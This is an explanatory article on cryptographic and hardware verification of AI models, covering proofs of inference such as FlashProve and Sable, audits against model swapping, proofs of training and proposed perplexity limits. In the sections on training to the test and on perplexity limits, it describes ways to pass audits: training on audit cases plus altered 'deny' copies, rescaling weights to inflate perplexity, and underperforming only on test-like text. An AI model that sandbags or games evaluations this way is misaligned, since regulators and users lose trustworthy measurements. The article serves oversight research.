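*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) addresses these problems by having the server commit to its logits, the scores it gave to possible next tokens, as well as to the weights. The server sends the commitment to its logits with each answer. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer and asks for a proof only after receiving the answer. The server then has to prove how far its committed scores are from those of the advertised model at full precision. Using a different model produces much larger differences than rounding does. To pass, a provider that had not run the advertised model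 would have had to guess that model's scores before sending the commitment.

When Guo and colleagues replaced a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with an 8-billion-parameter one, they detected 42% to 99% of the smaller model's individual answers, depending on the test. They detected cruder rounding less often, at rates of 1.3% to 10.3% across four models. Even at a detection rate of 1%, about 3,000 audits would give a 95% chance of catching a provider that cheats on a tenth of its requests.

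Recording the scores slowed the service by 1% or less. The prototype ran the audits in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can provide evidence of which code it runs, instead of using zero-knowledge proofs. Even so, each audit took 400 to 900 times as long as producing the original answer. The experiment supports random audits as a method, but it doesn't show that zero-knowledge proofs are practical for models of this size.

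*Attestable Audits* (2025) uses similar hardware to verify benchmark results. The developer and the auditor upload the encrypted model and test, and the hardware runs the test and certifies the result. This avoids slow proofs but requires trusting the chip's manufacturer.

Customers have few good options if the provider offers neither proofs nor trusted hardware. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found no software method that reliably detects model swapping by a determined provider. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) reports that realistic swapping strategies easily defeat checks based only on a model's outputs.

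### Training to the test

A provider can train a bad model on the test questions, then serve that same model and pass every check. South and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical insurer that wants to deny claims but has to pass an accuracy audit on cases it has already seen. The insurer trains a model on those cases, labelled with the correct decisions, and on slightly altered copies of each case, labelled "deny". The model then gets the audit cases right and denies almost everything else. In one experiment, a model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on new data from the same source.

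A proof that the insurer trained the model correctly would not help, because the deception is in the data. The attack worked on decision trees, and early experiments suggest that it extends to neural networks. Luck and colleagues examined nine published proof schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. South and colleagues' protocol was not among the nine, but it has the same weakness whenever the provider knows the test before committing to the weights.

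South and colleagues suggest that a company or regulator could keep a benchmark secret. It would stay secret only until its first use, because the provider has to see the questions to run the model and make the proofs. Luck and colleagues propose that the provider commit to its weights before the auditor draws a new test at random. With 10,000 questions, an auditor who wants an error rate of at most 5% could accept a measured rate of up to 7%. A model with a true error rate of 9% or more would then have less than a 0.1% chance of passing.

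At the 2024 speeds, proving 10,000 answers would take 50 minutes for the small perceptron but about 322 days for nanoGPT, even with one token per answer. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) offers protocols to reduce this time. The owner evaluates the model on a large random sample, and the auditor checks only a small part of the results. The protocols assume that the model doesn't change during the audit, which a commitment to the weights could guarantee.

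In a simple version using EZKL, the provider would publish all 10,000 answers before the auditor picks some for proof. To raise its score by two percentage points, the provider would have to falsify at least 2% of the answers. Proofs for 150 randomly chosen answers would have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one false answer, and generating them for nanoGPT would take less than five days. The saving is much smaller for coding tests, where changing one token can turn a failed program into a working one, so the auditor would need proofs of every token in each solution it checked.

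## Provers for larger models, and what they offer AI governance

The largest language model in the 2024 experiment, nanoGPT, had 250,000 parameters. In November 2026 Anthropic published a prover that handles a model with 1.6 million times as many parameters on one graphics processor. The newer provers mostly use different mathematics from EZKL's, and they can prove a whole text at once instead of one token at a time.

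### EZKL's rivals

Daniel Kang's zkml (2022), like EZKL, compiled models into Halo2 circuits. *The Cost of Intelligence* (Cao, Cosby and colleagues, 2023), from the start-up Modulus Labs, compared Halo2 with five other proof systems by measuring the time and memory each took on perceptrons of increasing size. It argued for a prover built specifically for machine learning.

*Bionetta* (2025) describes one such prover, from the companies Rarimo and Distributed Lab. In its proof system, additions and multiplications by a constant add no constraints, so Bionetta writes the weights into the circuit as constants. A layer with 2,000 inputs and 100 outputs then needs about 3,700 constraints, compared with about 200,000 in a Halo2 circuit. But the weights have to be public, so Bionetta can't prove anything about a secret model.

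Jolt Atlas and DeepProve use sumcheck, a method for proving that a long list of numbers has a claimed total. In each round, the prover uses a random number to fold the list to half its length. A million entries shrink to one in 20 rounds, which takes about two million steps, and the verifier checks only the last value against a commitment. Sumcheck takes less computation than Halo2 because the prover can skip committing to many of the intermediate values and the work grows only in proportion to the length of the list.

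DeepProve, from Lagrange Labs, also avoids making a separate proof for every token. A transformer needs many runs to generate a text, but it can score every position of a finished text in one run. The system therefore proves that the finished output is correct instead of proving each generation step. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports proving 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, with verification taking 1 to 3.7 seconds. EZKL needed 2,781 seconds per token for nanoGPT, so DeepProve was about 8,000 times as fast on GPT-2, a model 500 times as large. Some of that gap is due to differences in hardware.

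The documented head-to-head comparisons with EZKL come from its competitors. *Bionetta* confirms that DeepProve is faster than EZKL, and reports that Halo2-based tools took over 20 minutes even on relatively small models. It also reports that DeepProve's proofs reached several megabytes for small networks and that its outputs contained significant errors. It rates EZKL well for accuracy and gives it the top mark for the range of models it accepts, because EZKL takes general ONNX files. Jolt Atlas now takes ONNX files too.

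EZKL's other strength is its small proofs, although the evidence conflicts. The Bionetta report mentions a Halo2 proof of more than 70 gigabytes, but that figure is probably for a proving key, since EZKL's proof for nanoGPT was 0.7 megabytes. The report also lists EZKL verification keys of up to 4.2 megabytes, about a thousand times the size South and colleagues measured, and rates EZKL lower for use on Ethereum as a result.

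### FlashProve

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare developed FlashProve. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it and reports a test on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model whose weights Meta publishes. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model. In many of its layers, a router sends each token to one of 128 separate networks and to one more that all tokens share. The model therefore uses only about 17 billion parameters for each token, and FlashProve proves only the computation that involves them, along with the router's choice.

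A provider using FlashProve first spends about 39 minutes computing a commitment to the weights, which then covers roughly 16 million requests, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. After the provider sends a reply, a GPU repeats the computation and generates the proof. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and a customer can check it in 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. FlashProve also relies on sumcheck, with about 2,000 instances per inference according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统*. Its security rests on hash functions, so unlike EZKL, it doesn't need a trusted setup.

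*17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), citing the technical paper, reports that one H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, takes about 58 seconds to prove a single request and 223 seconds to prove 24 together. The batch rate is 110 tokens a second, the speed that Anthropic advertises. That figure counts every token in each window, including the customer's prompt. In the main test, each proof checked one output token, the one that follows the window, and showed that the committed model gave it the highest score. The GPU therefore certified one output token every nine seconds in the batch of 24.

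An optional FlashProve setting checks every token of a stored reply. It took no measurable extra time and certified about 39 reply tokens a second. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, notes that this setting's test is looser than requiring each token to have the highest score. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, which most chatbots use. If a provider cuts a reply short, the proof still passes for the shorter reply.

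Proving took 72 times as much GPU time as running the model, and 94 times at the heaviest load. For the comparison, the team ran an 8-bit version of Maverick on eight H100s and counted only the prefill, the stage in which a model reads a prompt all at once. Writing a reply token by token uses more GPU time than reading the same number of tokens, so the ratio would be lower for long replies. The only earlier proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, though on a much smaller machine.

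Anthropic's model Claude helped build FlashProve. Claude's choices can be hard to audit, so the team wrote the main security guarantees as computer-checked proofs in the language Lean, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). EZKL has no documented equivalent of these proofs. The guarantees apply to the protocol as written in Lean, and Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. The release includes a slow verifier written in Lean, which gave the same results as the fast one on every test proof.

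Solberg's own prover, Sable, appeared in the same month and makes different trade-offs:

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Main test model | Llama 4 Maverick, about 17 billion parameters active per token | Qwen2.5-32B, all 32 billion active |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Longest text proved | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Output covered | One token by default | The whole reply, including sampling and where it stops |
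| Time to prove | 223 s for 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | 92.5 s for one text of 4,096 tokens |
| Proof size | 18.78 MB | 141 MB |
| Time to check on one core or thread | 21 s | 19 s |
| Cost relative to running the model | about 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times |

The last row is only a rough guide, because it compares each prover with different serving software. Sable suits models with published weights, because each proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak enough of a secret model to matter. The start-up Attestable is also selling proofs for language models. It announced $20 million in seed funding on 11 August, and its system accepts texts of up to 16,000 tokens, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*.

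### The model that providers actually serve

All these systems prove an integer version of the model, while providers normally serve one that uses floating-point numbers, the computer's form of decimals. Solberg notes that FlashProve's integer Maverick chose a different top token from the 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If mismatches were independent and occurred at 6.8% of positions, fewer than one in 1,000 replies of 100 tokens would match throughout, so an honest provider would fail a strict check on almost every reply of that length.

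Solberg answers that the provider should serve the integer model itself, though this reduces accuracy somewhat. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same top token as the original 86.3% of the time. The loss on whole tasks may be small, since the integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

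Song (2026), an independent researcher, rejects the integer stand-in in *FlashProve-Next* and adds that a failed proof could itself leak information, because whether the two versions disagree depends on hidden values inside the model. Instead, the provider serves its normal model, records the values passed between blocks of computation, and proves a random selection of blocks to within a set rounding error. Under the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation on every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the cost by 6.6. Song's main full demonstration used a model with 0.6 billion parameters, so the method has not yet been shown to work at Maverick's scale.

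### Which model answered, and how it scored

Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help verify "AI pacing" rules, which would limit how quickly developers build more capable systems. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) lists the proposed uses. Regulators could check that a provider serves only approved models, or that its hardware is running inference. Laboratories could detect tampering on their servers, and users could trace where a text came from.

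The check for approved models is the closest to being practical. A regulator could record the commitment of each model it approves and then demand proofs for replies chosen at random. The proving overhead, 70 to 95 times ordinary inference, would apply only to the replies the regulator picks. Catching a provider that uses another model for 1% of its replies would take about 300 proofs, or about 48 minutes on one H100 at FlashProve's speed, however many customers the provider has. Each proof would need to cover a whole reply, because a cheaper model often produces the same individual token as the approved one.

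The proofs still arrive after the replies, so they can't undo a leak of information through a tampered answer.

Test scores have also become much faster to prove. If each HumanEval problem and its solution fit into 1,024 tokens, FlashProve could cover all 164 in seven batches, which would take 26 minutes. At the 2024 speeds, this would take about 2.9 years even for the far smaller nanoGPT. The verifier could then run the programs to see which work. But in many current tests, an agent works for hours and fills a context far longer than 1,024 tokens. Longer texts also take more computation per token, and at 16,384 tokens the attention layers account for about half of Sable's work.

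Anthropic also imagines proofs that a search found nothing. Before releasing software, a company could prove that a named model spent at least a million tokens looking for flaws in a patch and reported none. At 39 reply tokens a second, one H100 would need about seven hours for the proofs. They would show that the search took place, but a million tokens spread over short, isolated attempts is a weak search.

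### How a model was trained

A proof of training shows that a stated procedure, run on committed data, produced the committed weights. It could let a regulator confirm that a developer left out a forbidden dataset or stopped after the declared number of steps. *zkLLMPoT* applies this method to language models, but no developer has published such a proof for a frontier training run.

Cost is a much bigger obstacle to proving training than to proving inference. Suppose a training run uses 10,000 GPUs for 90 days. If proving took 70 times as long as training, the low end of FlashProve's ratio for inference, the same GPUs would need about 17 years. A developer that spends billions of dollars on a run would probably refuse even a proof that only doubled the cost.

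Random checks help less for training than for inference. A developer could commit to the weights after every training step and prove only the steps that an auditor picks. With 300 picks, the auditor would probably catch a developer that faked 1% of the steps. But 300 picks would almost certainly miss a single false step among a million, and that one step is enough to replace the declared weights with a secret model's.

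Even a complete proof leaves the data open to manipulation, as the insurer in Luck and colleagues' example shows.

### How much computing a developer used

Enforcing a limit on computing requires evidence that a developer did no more than a certain amount of work, but proofs of inference or training show only that it did at least the work it declared. 孙 points out that a company could use FlashProve to prove that it had served customers all month, even if it had also trained another model during that time.

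A regulator could try to close the gap by accounting for the time of every chip. If a company has 1,000 declared chips and its proven inference would keep 900 busy, only 100 remain for training. This fails if the company has chips the regulator doesn't know about. A proof also isn't tied to a machine, so the company could serve its customers from undeclared chips and train on the declared ones. Song writes that FlashProve-Next's statement is about possession of a valid record of the computation, "not about which GPU executed what".

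The regulator would also need proofs for nearly all of the company's inference, not just a sample, and generating them would take many times more hardware than the service itself. Counting chips, inspecting data centres and measuring their electricity use would give more direct evidence of the total. Proofs could then help show what some of the known chips had been used for.

### Cheaper checks and what they require

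Secure hardware, such as a trusted execution environment, avoids the computation needed to generate a proof, but the verifier has to trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware and the chip's resistance to physical attack. Song adds that this check works only on particular GPUs, not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

Re-running a sample of replies takes about as much computation as producing them did. The auditor needs the weights, the full prompt and the random numbers used for sampling, which customers of a closed model never have. A regulator with legal powers might get them. An inspector who can test the weights on the developer's premises could do 70 or more re-runs with the computation needed for one proof. Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore worth the extra computation mainly where no outsider may have access to the weights, as between rival companies or hostile states.

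Anchuri and colleagues propose a lighter proof, in which the provider commits to a record of the whole computation and reveals a few values along random paths from the output back to the input. This cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds. The method relies on a statistical assumption that models which behave differently leave different records, and it doesn't guarantee that false statements fail. In experiments on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, several natural ways of faking the record didn't work, though a cleverer attack might succeed. They recommend the method for providers who answer many queries and would be penalized if caught cheating.

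### A test case: limits on perplexity

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a developer show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web reported the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. It is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the tokens that actually come next in a passage. A perfect predictor would score 1, while a model that gives two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 would score 4, because the geometric mean of those probabilities is 1/4.

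Perplexity should be unusually easy to prove. The text is fixed, so there is no sampling to check, and the model can score a passage in one run. A developer could commit to its weights, let a regulator choose the passage, and prove the score without releasing the weights. At 110 tokens a second, a million tokens would take one H100 about two and a half hours for a model like Maverick. This is an inference from how the score works, not part of the reported proposal. FlashProve would need new constraints, because it currently checks a token's rank, not its exact probability.

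A limit also reverses the usual incentive, because the developer gains if its model looks weaker. Rounding already makes a model look weaker, since the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had a perplexity 8.3% higher than the original's. A regulator would have to allow for this difference.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also expects relying on perplexity to push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour instead of accurate prediction.

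A proof would not stop some kinds of gaming. Suppose a model gives the right one of two tokens a probability of 0.9. If the developer halves the weights of the last layer, that probability falls to 0.75 and the perplexity on that token rises from 1.11 to 1.33. The model still ranks every token in the same order, and the serving software can restore the original probabilities by doubling the scores. The developer could then give a valid proof of the worse perplexity for the exact weights it serves. A regulator could prevent this by asking for the best perplexity at any scaling of the scores, but that would not expose a model trained to predict badly only on text that looks like the test.
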